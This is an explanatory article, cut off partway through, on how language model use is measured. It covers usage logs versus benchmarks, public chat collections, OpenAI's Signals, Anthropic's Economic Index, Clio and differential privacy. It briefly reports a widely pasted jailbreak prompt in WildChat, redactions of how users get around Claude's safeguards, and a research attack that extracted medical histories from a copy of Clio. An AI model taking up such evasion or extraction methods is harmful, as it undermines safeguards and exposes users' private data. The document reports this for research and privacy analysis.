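# How language models are used in practice: usage logs compared with benchmarks

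## What usage logs, benchmarks and demonstrations each measure

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes text in response. Most people use one through a chat product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Microsoft's Copilot. Other companies also build the same models into their software, where users don't see them, and programmers use them for tasks that run for hours.

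Most public evidence about language models concerns what they can do rather than what people do with them. Much of it comes from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and *demonstrations*, which are single worked cases that somebody chose to show. Evidence about use comes from *surveys*, in which people describe their own use, and *usage logs*, which are the records that a company running a model (a provider) keeps of the requests it receives. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) complain that existing accounts rely on benchmarks and demonstrations.

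### One request and the record it leaves

Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot for a less hostile-sounding refund policy. The browser sends the request to the provider's servers, along with the owner's account, the time and the internet address. The server adds any earlier messages from the conversation and splits the text into *tokens*, the units a model reads and writes, which are usually words or parts of words. The model may call a tool, such as a web search, before it writes its reply token by token. The owner may then click a thumbs-up, ask for another version or close the window.

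The provider can record nearly all of this. Everything apart from the text is *metadata*, and researchers can learn a lot from metadata alone. Aubakirova and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a broker that passes requests on to hundreds of models, without access to the text of any request. Each record included the time, the model, the company serving it, the number of input and output tokens, the delay, whether the user cancelled, and whether the request involved tools.

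Even these plain fields need careful interpretation. The output count includes the "reasoning" tokens that some models write before they answer, so a short reply can have a high count. Location is harder to interpret because sources determine it differently. OpenAI uses the rough location of a user's internet address, and warns that private networks and mobile connections can make this inaccurate. Aubakirova and colleagues used the account's billing location. If the Sydney shop belonged to a chain that pays its bills from Texas, its request would count as Australian by OpenAI's method and American by theirs.

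A usage log includes the purpose of a request only if the user states it. Researchers later label whether the request was for work, what sort of task it was and whether the reply was good, usually with a *classifier*, a program that assigns each conversation to a category. In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) used one to sort conversations into more than 30 kinds of output, from recipes to database queries.

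When a usage log includes user ratings, they are the closest it has to a judgment of the answers' quality. On the public website Chatbot Arena, visitors see answers from two models and vote for the better one. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) uses three releases of such data, the largest with about 140,000 conversations. But a vote records only which answer a visitor preferred, and that answer may be wrong. The log also doesn't record what happens after the conversation, such as whether the shop adopted the policy or whether customers complained less.

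### Chat products, APIs and agents

The shop owner used a chat product, but software can reach the same model through an *API*, an interface built for programs. The shop's ordering system could send the model one request per refund, hundreds a day, with nobody reading most of the replies. The provider would then see the account of whoever wrote the ordering system, but often nothing about the shop's customer.

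An *agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code runner or a browser. Anthropic sells two, Claude Code for programming and Cowork for more general work. One instruction to an agent can trigger a long series of model calls that no person typed.

The product people use affects what a log contains, even when the task is the same. Anthropic's June report compared conversations that produced a blog post or an article. The requests were similar, but the median conversation in chat or Cowork had 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. These two count equally if a researcher counts conversations, but the chat or Cowork conversation counts thirteen times as much if the researcher counts human messages. Anthropic counted sessions in a study of Claude Code (about 400,000, from some 235,000 people), while Aubakirova and colleagues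 mostly count tokens.

Better models don't fully explain the difference. Claude Code sessions do run on stronger models more often, with 54% using Opus, Anthropic's more capable line, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But when Anthropic compared only conversations that ran on its Sonnet models, Claude Code users still left more of the decisions to the model, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. A log of chat use is therefore an unreliable guide to agent use, even for the same model.

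### What each kind of evidence can answer

A benchmark tests whether a model can do chosen tasks under fixed conditions. GPQA-Diamond, for example, is a set of hard multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Every model gets the same questions, and its score is the share it answers correctly. This makes the comparison easy to run and repeat. Usage logs don't allow the same comparison, because two models in everyday use never get the same requests from the same users.

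A single benchmark score can be used to estimate two different quantities. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US standards agency released in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, or performance on the exact questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain because the test contains only a sample of that population. The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, where n is the number of questions. If a model gets 80% of 200 questions right, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 74% to 86%. A reliable difference between two models on the fixed test can therefore be unreliable as evidence of a difference on the wider population.

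Neither quantity measures how well a model performs on what people ask. The benchmark's designers chose the kinds of questions it represents, and only a usage log can show how much those questions overlap with the requests of shop owners in Sydney.

A benchmark also has no user and nothing at stake. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that this is the central defect: benchmarks describe a model's outputs, when the thing that matters is what happens to the person. They define the *utility* of a system as a difference,

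U = C_after − C_before,

where C is a list of measures of how well a given person can reach a given goal in a given setting, such as the quality of their decisions or how much they retain. U can be negative, for instance if a student finishes the exercise with help and learns less from it. In support they collect 28 deployment cases in which good scores went with poor results. The definition is useful, but the cases are weaker evidence than the number suggests. Nobody drew them at random, so they give no idea of how often scores mislead, and some, like a hospital alarm for sepsis, do not involve language models. NIST takes a milder line in announcing a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*: such tests cannot meet every aim of evaluation, but they may be particularly useful where time, expertise or resources are short.

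A demonstration shows that a model did something once, which is enough to refute a claim that it cannot. It does not show how often the model succeeds. A video of a model building a working website from one sentence could come from a model that succeeds every time, or from one that succeeded on the fortieth attempt, after an engineer had reworded the sentence. The video also does not show whether anyone outside the demonstration wants the website.

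Surveys record what people report doing. They can cover what no single provider's logs can, including work done with a rival's product, opinions, and people who do not use AI at all. For example, Anthropic surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026 as the baseline for a larger study of coding agents. But people remember imperfectly, and some are more likely to respond than others. For another survey, launched in April 2026, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to a sample of their own sessions. In the June report, respondents thought AI could do a larger share of their work than the logs showed people in their occupation handing to Claude. Both findings can be true, because respondents were judging what AI could do rather than what it already does, few people perform every task in their occupation, and the survey mostly reached people who use AI a lot.

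A usage log records what people sent to a model. Anthropic argued that Clio, its tool for analysing Claude conversations in bulk, can reveal uses nobody had listed because it groups real conversations by topic. The designer of a safety test, by contrast, has to know in advance what to look for.

Usage logs don't record whether a model's answers were correct. If a business owner asks a model to write a refund policy and then asks for a second version, the owner may be dissatisfied with the first or may just have changed their mind. The number of requests also doesn't measure how much a task matters. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis dominated researchers' Claude sessions, while the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked ideation and data gathering as more important to their results.

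Usage logs also leave out tasks people never tried, and this gap is harder to work around. Wan and colleagues point out that even a company's private logs cover only the ways people use AI now. A log with no requests about reviewing building permits would look the same whether the model is bad at the task, the clerks' employers forbid using it for that, the clerks prefer another company's product, or no clerk has thought to ask.

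### O*NET

To count uses, researchers need a list of uses. Many of them borrow O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks that make them up. Wan and colleagues give the size of three of its levels, with software developers as their example:

| Level | Number in O*NET | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occupation | 1,016 | Software developers |
| Detailed work activity | 2,087 | Modify software programs to improve performance |
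| Task | 18,796 | Modify existing software to fix errors, adapt it to new hardware or improve its performance |

O*NET lists 17 tasks for software developers. Besides the one in the table, they include directing software testing and analysing users' needs to judge whether a design is feasible. Each task belongs to one occupation, but an activity can group similar tasks from several occupations. O*NET also has two broader levels, intermediate and generalized work activities.

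Companies have classified conversations at different levels of detail. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares three of their studies. Anthropic had Claude sort about a million conversations into groups of O*NET tasks. Microsoft matched about 200,000 Copilot conversations to O*NET's intermediate activities. OpenAI did the same with about a million ChatGPT conversations, but reported the results at the broader level of generalized activities. A request to fix a bug could therefore be counted as a programmer's task in Anthropic's figures and under a much broader heading in OpenAI's.

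An O*NET label also describes the request, not the person who made it. A teenager's request for help fixing a homemade game is classified as software developers' work. In Anthropic's linked survey, 23% of respondents worked in management, but management tasks made up only 4% of Claude sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that managers use Claude for things other than managing, which seems right. A table of O*NET shares therefore doesn't show how many users hold each job.

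### From public collections to regular releases

The first large collections of conversations were public. From April 2023, the WildChat project offered free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share their conversations. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes the first release, which runs to May 2024 and contains a million conversations with full text, rough location and scrambled internet addresses. LMSYS-Chat-1M, also from 2023, added a million conversations with 25 models, collected from Chatbot Arena and an earlier demo site. Outsiders can read and re-sort all of these conversations, and still do. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) selected 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat for *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*.

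Large studies of companies' own logs followed in 2025. Anthropic launched its Economic Index in February. It sampled about a million Claude conversations from seven days and then kept those related to work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). OpenAI had released its study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations by September, when Library Learning Space (2025) summarised it. The OpenRouter study, which covered 100 trillion tokens, came out in December.

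In 2026 the releases became regular. Anthropic (2026) published an Economic Index report in January on conversations from the previous November, and another in March on one week in February (Anthropic, 2026). The June report replaced one-week samples, which can miss short-lived changes in use, with continuous sampling. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

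OpenAI began its own series on February 20 with *Signals data* (2026), which covered messages from July 2024 to the end of 2025. By the October edition, *Signals individual data* (2026), the series ran to September 2026. The series leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it probably understates technical and business use, as OpenAI acknowledges. Anyone may reuse the figures with attribution (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, *Download data and methodology*). OpenAI's data are tables of shares without the underlying conversations, so outsiders cannot re-sort the conversations as they can with WildChat.

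The newest company studies look at a single profession, scientists. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), published on November 5, analysed 207,000 research sessions. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), published a day later, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Data analysis was central to the Claude sessions, while reading and writing made up more than half of the average ChatGPT scientist's messages. The first study counted sessions, many of them with a coding agent, and the second counted messages, so the difference in results may reflect how use was counted as much as what the scientists did.

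## Why usage data is scarce and what has been released

Anthropic holds the Claude sessions, OpenAI holds the ChatGPT messages, and each publishes figures that it computed itself. No outsider has either log, so none can count both groups of scientists' use in the same way to find out whether they really worked differently. Anthropic concedes the problem in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Outside researchers can use the companies' published analyses, which often answer the companies' own questions, or public collections of conversations, which skew towards casual use.

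### What keeps logs private

People tell chatbots things they would not post in public. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) lists harms that a release of usage data must not cause, including revealing that a named person discussed their bankruptcy with Claude, letting readers work out that someone has a serious illness, and exposing a company's unannounced product plans.

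Deleting names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous. Before releasing the public collection WildChat, Zhao, Ren and colleagues ran software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and web links in at least ten languages (*WildChat*, 2024). Such software is good at finding details with a familiar form, but it would probably miss a message about a rent dispute at the only left-handed guitar shop in a Sydney suburb, which identifies the owner to anyone who lives nearby. The risk grows when one person's conversations are linked, because one may mention a suburb and another an illness. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could link a person's WildChat conversations using the scrambled internet addresses and browser details in the release.

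Privacy law makes this difficulty a legal risk. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists prompts and uploaded files among the personal data it collects. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, and publishing a question is a different use from answering it. The regulation doesn't cover anonymous data, so companies try to make their releases anonymous. Anthropic uses criteria from draft European guidance, which say that nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, match it to other information, or infer anything specific about an individual. Tables of counts can meet these criteria, though a million raw conversations almost certainly can't.

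Employers that buy chatbot accounts for their staff also typically get contracts that limit what the provider may do with the staff's text, and some API customers arrange for the provider to keep no text after it has answered. When Anthropic opened some of its data to outside researchers in spring 2026, it left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, and it included Claude Code sessions only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. OpenAI's public series, Signals, omits business accounts, and OpenAI (2026) also excludes people who have opted out of having their data used for training. Much of the published evidence about work therefore comes from personal accounts. The API figures in Anthropic's Economic Index are an exception, but they cover only requests sent directly to Anthropic.

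Logs also have commercial value, and *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) notes that companies often hold them back for competitive reasons. One of the paper's experiments suggests why. A small open model trained on 45,000 conversations that people had held with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models scored 6.03 on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality. Vicuna, an established open chatbot of the same size, scored 6.17 after training on eleven times as much text. If a company published its logs, rivals could train on its model's answers. Rivals could also learn from users' questions what its customers want.

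Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, whose parameters are public, and run it on their own computer, where no central provider can log the requests. Websites that distribute these models can count downloads, but not how much each copy is used. Aubakirova and colleagues measure open-weight use on OpenRouter, but they count only requests to copies that companies host for others. Local use probably differs in content from hosted use, since people often run models locally to keep confidential text in-house.

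### Conversations anyone can read

Researchers without access to a company's logs have collected their own by running free chatbots. Zhao and colleagues asked visitors to the WildChat site for consent twice, first in an agreement about collecting, using and sharing data, and then in a pop-up about publication. Visitors could chat only after accepting both. Zheng and colleagues put the consent for LMSYS-Chat-1M in the terms of use, which visitors had to accept but may not have read. Neither site required an account.

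Collecting data this way is expensive because the researchers pay for every answer. Zhao and colleagues suspended their GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 for budget reasons, so WildChat has no GPT-4 conversations from those months.

Wan and colleagues pooled 4,499,105 conversations from the main public collections. About 3.2 million came from WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release, and 1 million from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The rest came from three releases of Chatbot Arena votes, with about 55,000, 100,000 and 140,000 conversations. The total may count some conversations twice, since LMSYS-Chat-1M also draws on Chatbot Arena.

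The people in these collections are not typical customers. Zheng and colleagues think most of their users were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions for this reason. Someone testing a chatbot may ask a riddle whose answer they already know, which a person relying on it would have little reason to do. Nearly half the conversations are with one version of Vicuna, largely because the site offered Vicuna by default, and fewer than 1% are with GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues also found groups of near-identical prompts that appear to come from scripts.

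About 30% of WildChat's users had internet addresses in Russia, China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, so the free site may have been the easiest way for many of them to use it. OpenAI excludes countries where it doesn't operate from its own rankings, so WildChat and Signals partly describe different populations. WildChat also contains more sexual material than most collections. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6% of its user messages, compared with 3% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and nearly nine in ten of the flagged WildChat messages were flagged as sexual. Users at 211 addresses pasted the same prompt for getting around the model's restrictions a total of 3,903 times. Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted some of this.

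The direction of a dataset's bias is hard to guess from where its chatbot is hosted. Zhao and colleagues expected people in IT to dominate WildChat because its chatbot was hosted on Hugging Face, a site for machine learning developers, and they warned that coding questions might be too common. But when they classified 1,000 of the conversations, only 6.7% of the English ones began with a coding request, while 61.9% began with a request for creative writing or help with writing. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, also reports a cluster of WildChat requests for Midjourney prompts, which are instructions for an AI image generator. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, by contrast, most questions concerned coding and software. The two teams sorted conversations by different methods, so the gap isn't exact, but it is too large for both collections to resemble ordinary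 use.

Anthropic's work with outside researchers gives more direct evidence of the mismatch. The researchers couldn't read Claude conversations, so they first tested their classification questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the text. Anthropic reports that some questions worked well there but produced misleading categories for Claude conversations.

The collections are also getting old. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) studies how chatbot conversations go wrong, using WildChat transcripts that end in May 2024 and come mostly from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. WildChat-4.8M runs to July 2025, but its later part is hard to use. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports large spikes in the number of daily conversations and addresses, apparently from activity that wasn't conversation, and discards everything from September 2024 onwards. It also drops 3,099 addresses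 that had produced 677,000 conversations, or about 218 each. If the later data is indeed unusable, the public record of everyday chat stops more than two years ago, before most people had used an agent.

### Tables from OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies' own releases are much more recent. The first version of OpenAI's Signals, from February 2026, had 16 tables based on a sample of 100,000 messages from each month. The tables break messages down by topic, by whether they relate to work, and by features such as the sender's age group or account type. OpenAI adds random noise to the figures to protect privacy.

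At first, the only country-level data in Signals was a ranking by messages per person. In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) introduced country-by-country tables of what people use ChatGPT for. For example, the share of messages involving images and other media is available for 126 countries. OpenAI now publishes business figures separately, as Enterprise Signals.

Each row in the tables of Anthropic's Economic Index gives one measurement for one place and one category, such as the number of conversations in a country that involve a certain task, according to Anthropic's *Data Documentation* for the January 2026 release. The June release gives monthly figures in two groups, one for chat and Cowork together and one for direct API traffic. It has no separate group for Claude Code, although Anthropic compares Claude Code with chat at length in the report. In July, Anthropic (2026)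 added a way to query the data through Claude, and the full files remain free to download. The Index's public dashboard is marked as updated on June 26.

### What an outsider can recompute

The releases allow very different kinds of checking:

| Can an outsider... | Public conversations | Signals (version 1.0) | Economic Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| read the text? | Yes | No | No |
| sort it into new categories? | Yes | No | No |
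| count conversations or messages? | Yes | No, only shares and ranks | Yes, within Anthropic's sample |
| combine categories freely? | Yes | No, only as far as the tables allow | No, only as far as the tables allow |
| follow a user over time? | Roughly, in WildChat | No | No |

Most of the Signals tables give *conditional shares*, meaning the share of messages of one kind among messages of another kind. An outsider can multiply these to get figures that OpenAI didn't print. To find the share of all messages that are both about writing and for work, the calculation is

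P(writing and work) = P(writing) × P(work | writing),

where the vertical bar means "among". If writing made up 25% of messages in some month, and 60% of writing messages were for work, then 15% of all messages would be writing for work.

An outsider can also turn some of the tables around. Signals gives the share of writing messages that come from people with typically feminine first names. A researcher may want the reverse, the share of those people's messages that are about writing:

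P(writing | feminine) = P(feminine | writing) × P(writing) ÷ P(feminine).

If users with feminine names send half of all messages and 60% of writing messages, and writing is 25% of the total, then writing makes up 30% of their messages (0.6 × 0.25 ÷ 0.5). But the tables by name leave out everyone whose first name isn't typical of one gender, while the table of topics includes them. The result holds only if the people left out write about similar things to everyone else.

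Outsiders can only do these calculations for variables that OpenAI cross-tabulated. The first version has a table of names by topic and a table of work by topic, but none that combines all three, so an outsider can't work out whether women use ChatGPT for writing at work more than men do. Outsiders also can't split the published topics into finer ones, because OpenAI merges its classifier's 24 labels into seven topics before release. Health and fitness questions are grouped with tutoring under "practical guidance", so there is no separate figure for health.

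The tables also omit totals. If a topic's share fell from 20% to 15% while the total number of messages doubled, messages on that topic would have grown by half, but the tables would show only the fall. Similarly, ranks don't show how large the differences are, so the country in first place could send twice as many messages per person as the country in tenth, or barely more.

Anthropic's files include counts but have gaps. As Wan and colleagues report, the January release lists an O*NET task only if it had at least 15 conversations or 5 different accounts. Only 17.2% of tasks qualify, and an outsider can't tell whether a missing task had a few conversations or none. The June files give monthly totals, which are too coarse to reproduce some of the charts published with them. Anthropic found a spike in tax questions in daily data and an evening peak in recipe requests in hourly data, and neither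 would show up in monthly totals.

Outsiders also can't check whether either company labelled its conversations correctly. OpenAI publishes its full classifier instructions, so anyone can run them on WildChat and look for mistakes. But that would test the instructions only on WildChat's users, and Anthropic's partners found that good results on WildChat don't always carry over to other data.

### Other ways to get conversations

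Users can donate their chats. People posted ChatGPT conversations on a site called ShareGPT, and Zhao and colleagues count 94,145 of them in the collection that researchers use, with 92% of the turns in English. People rarely post dull conversations, so these donations favour impressive or funny ones. Researchers can reduce this bias by asking volunteers for their entire chat history, which ChatGPT lets users export, but the volunteers still choose whether to take part.

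Some market research firms record the browsing of people who agree to join a panel. Rand Fishkin, who runs an audience research company, found in a 2023 analysis of millions of ChatGPT sessions that programming help made up 30% of use, according to Zheng and colleagues. Panels can track the same person's use of both ChatGPT and Claude, which neither company can do. They capture phone app use less well and don't capture API traffic.

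The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from online platforms and search engines to study risks to society, but only from services that the European Commission has designated as very large. Lawmakers wrote the Act mainly with social networks, marketplaces and search in mind, and it is uncertain how much access it could give researchers to private chatbot conversations.

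Courts have more direct power to obtain usage data. In November 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to the *New York Times* and other publishers, which are suing it for copyright infringement. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. This dataset is several times the size of all the public collections combined, but the publishers' lawyers and experts may not share it with researchers because it is evidence covered by confidentiality rules.

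### Who chooses the questions

For recent data, researchers mostly depend on companies describing the products they sell. The companies choose what to measure, which results to publish and how to present them. OpenAI, for example, benefits if governments and employers believe that ChatGPT is spreading quickly and is useful at work. Its reports could give a flattering overall picture even if every number in them is correct.

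In its August post, OpenAI says that AI is "moving from something people ask to something they put to work". Its main evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something when they are working as when they aren't. That figure compares work with other use, but a shift would mean that the share of such messages was rising over time. Readers can check whether "doing" has grown by combining the monthly table of "asking", "doing" and "expressing" messages in Signals with the monthly share of work messages.

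Open tables therefore answer part of the objection. They let outsiders test the company's claims and draw their own conclusions, as Wan and colleagues did when they used Anthropic's figures to argue that people use Claude for far fewer tasks than it could help with. Published classifier instructions similarly let readers see and dispute a company's definitions. OpenAI's instructions, for instance, define a message as work if it is likely to be part of a job, such as a request to rewrite a complaint to human resources. But neither open tables nor published instructions help outsiders check a table that a company decides not to publish.

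OpenAI can also point to academic involvement. David Deming, a Harvard economist, co-wrote both the 2025 ChatGPT study and Signals. He has a reputation to protect outside OpenAI, which is some reassurance about the analysis, but he and his co-authors could study only what OpenAI made available. Harvard's ethics board approved the 2025 study, which is reassuring about the risks to the people whose data was used, but ethics boards don't assess whether a company has picked convenient questions.

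Anthropic has gone further by letting outside researchers choose the questions. In spring 2026 a Stanford group, an Oxford group and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. For example, the Stanford group asked how often people hand over work with serious consequences, and METR is estimating how much time coding agents save. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received only the grouped results. Anthropic believes these are the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. Its agreements let the researchers publish inconvenient findings, and it has released the grouped results for anyone to use.

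The studies were only partly independent. Anthropic chose research groups it already knew, paid for the analysis and, according to its appendix, kept the final say over what data to share. It removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study, mostly where the descriptions would have shown how people get around Claude's safeguards. It also withheld all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had made them misleading. The Oxford researchers could not check that decision against the conversations, though it may well have been right. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and as of August it had not decided whether it could offer the same access to more researchers.

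## How private conversations become published statistics

OpenAI and Anthropic produce most of their usage figures without anyone reading the conversations. Each company draws a sample, strips out identifying details and has a language model label or summarise each conversation. The company then groups the results, drops groups that are too small, and publishes the rest as shares of the total. The choices it makes in these steps can change a published figure as much as a real change in use can.

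### Drawing the sample and removing names

In OpenAI's sample for Signals, Chatterji and colleagues exclude business accounts, people who give their age as under 18, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. People are probably more likely to delete a conversation about a divorce than one about a spreadsheet, and banned accounts presumably contain more misuse than others, so Signals may understate personal conversations and misuse.

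The published shares also depend on how messages are sampled. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sampled conversations at random and then picked one message from each. For Signals, OpenAI samples directly from all messages, which gives long conversations more weight. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that the switch changed some shares, so anyone who extends the 2025 figures with Signals data may mistake a change in method for a change in use.

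Next, a language model removes names, addresses and similar details from the text. OpenAI has released a model for this called Privacy Filter, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI tackles a bad habit people have when interacting with AI* reports that the company uses a fine-tuned version internally. In OpenAI's tests on a public benchmark, the released model caught 98% of identifying details, and 94% of what it flagged was identifying. At a 98% catch rate, the filter would miss at least one detail in about 10% of conversations that contain five, assuming the misses are independent. The later steps therefore also have to protect privacy.

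### Clio: categories that come from the data

Anthropic built Clio to find out what people do with Claude without listing the possibilities first. Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024), it works roughly like this:

1. A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details. The shop owner's conversation might become "rewrite a shop's refund policy in a friendlier tone".
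2. Another model turns each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It starts with k centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the clusters settle.
4. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
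5. A larger Claude model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
6. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still gives something private away.

Claude also sorts the clusters into broader groups, so an analyst can start with a few dozen headings and work down to thousands of narrow ones. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analyzing 100,000 conversations with Anthropic's models of the time would cost $48.81, which is far less than human readers would cost.

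Among a million Claude conversations, Clio found one cluster in which people used Claude to run tabletop role-playing games and another in which they asked it to interpret their dreams.

The categories also depend partly on Anthropic's settings. Analysts choose the number of clusters, and Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations as a continuum without clear gaps between types. Refund policies might share a cluster with shipping notices and customer apologies if there are few clusters, but get their own if there are more. Two clusters can also describe the same activity, so the size of either one may understate how common that activity is.

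Broad headings can group conversations more oddly than narrow ones do. In Tamkin and colleagues' account of how Clio sorted WildChat conversations, one user wanted to reduce the graphics memory needed to train a language model, and another wanted examples of things that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". Clio put each in a sensible narrow cluster, but it put both under the broad heading "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". Readers would learn very little from a published percentage of conversations under that heading.

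Clio's results can also be incomplete. Tamkin and colleagues compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate, but summaries of long conversations sometimes left out some of the user's requests. The minimum cluster sizes hide rare behaviour by design, including a single case of very serious misuse. Anthropic switches off these minimums for safety investigations, so it can see patterns that its published statistics leave out. A few authorised staff can trace the results of those investigations back to accounts.

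To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of conversations about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%. These are good results, but the test was easier than analyzing real usage. The researchers gave Clio the 20 correct topics to assign its clusters to, so the 94% doesn't measure how well it creates broad categories by itself. The topics were also about equally common, whereas real usage has many rare ones.

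### The ChatGPT study: categories that come first

Chatterji and colleagues defined their categories first. For each set of labels, they wrote a prompt with the definitions and had a language model choose one label per message. According to David Deming's newsletter, forklightning, the labels covered whether the message was for work, its topic, what the user wanted from the exchange, how satisfied the user seemed, and which job activity the message matched. The job activities came from O*NET's intermediate level, with an addition that brought the total to 333.

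A single message can be hard to label without the ones before it. "Make it shorter" could refer to a refund policy or a wedding speech, so the classifier also receives up to ten earlier messages. Chatterji and colleagues cut each message in Signals to at most 5,000 characters. That limit should work for most chats, but it may fail when people paste in long documents. If the software keeps the beginning of each message, a question typed below a 30-page lease won't reach the classifier.

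Fixed categories make it easier to compare months because the definition of "writing" stays the same, whereas clusters can come out differently each time Clio runs. But a new kind of use has to be labeled "other" or given the nearest existing label. Each message also gets only one topic, even if it asks for two things. To get the same document, the shop owner might send "What should my refund policy say?", which would probably count as practical guidance, or "write my refund policy", which would count as writing.

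The labels can also change if a different model applies them. Deming writes that the 2025 study used GPT-5, while Signals launched with the smaller GPT-5 mini. The prompts were the same, but two models can label borderline messages differently.

Anthropic now also uses preset questions. For the January 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) had Claude answer specific questions about each anonymised transcript, such as whether the user was working, studying or doing something personal. Anthropic can track the answers over time, and open-ended clustering can reveal uses that the questions missed.

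The ChatGPT study also compared use across occupations and levels of education, which OpenAI's logs don't reliably show. Chatterji and colleagues obtained this information for a sample of users and analysed it in a *clean room*, a secure computing environment that combines two datasets without letting researchers see individual records. According to Harvard's D3 institute, an outside vendor held the data and ran only queries approved in advance. The clean room returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

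This let the researchers compare groups such as managers and engineers without learning any individual's job history. But if the sample contained 80 librarians, the researchers could report on them only as part of a larger group. The comparison also left out people whose jobs the vendor couldn't identify, which matters if they use ChatGPT differently from everyone else.

### What differential privacy guarantees

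A minimum group size doesn't always protect the people in the group. Suppose a query in a clean room shows that 41 of 101 accountants asked ChatGPT about debt. A second query leaves out one of those accountants and returns 40 of 100. Both groups are large enough to publish, but anyone who knows which accountant was left out can tell that this person asked about debt. Reviewing queries in advance helps only if the reviewer notices the overlap.

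Clio's protections also usually work but come with no guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final clusters when they audited a run on 5,000 conversations. But in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system, and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the invented patient conversations they targeted. Anthropic's outside auditors could not identify any users in 2026, though Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. Summaries that quote from conversations are riskier. In the *CanaryBench* (2026) tests, planted strings of text leaked into the summaries of 50 out of 52 clusters.

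*Differential privacy* offers a mathematical guarantee. The idea is to add random noise so that the published results would look much the same whether or not any one record was in the data. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Take any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every possible set of outcomes E,

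Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

Here ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. A smaller ε means more privacy. One record can change a probability by a factor of at most about 1.1 when ε = 0.1, and about 7.4 when ε = 2. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain message is in the data, results published with ε = 2 could raise that estimate to at most 88%, ignoring δ.

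OpenAI uses this method for Signals. In the first version, it set ε to 2 and δ to 1 divided by the number of messages sent in the period. It counted the messages in each category, added a random number to each count, and calculated each category's share from the noisy counts. These random numbers came from a normal distribution centred on zero, so they were as likely to raise a count as to lower it.

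The noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of one message on all the tables together. A message can appear in at most one category of each table. By OpenAI's reckoning it could affect 21 tables, with a weight of at most 1.5 in each, so its greatest total effect is

Δ = √(21 × 1.5²) ≈ 6.87.

Sampling reduces the noise OpenAI needs, because most messages never enter the sample at all. If s is the share of messages sampled, the noise only has to meet a looser limit within the sample:

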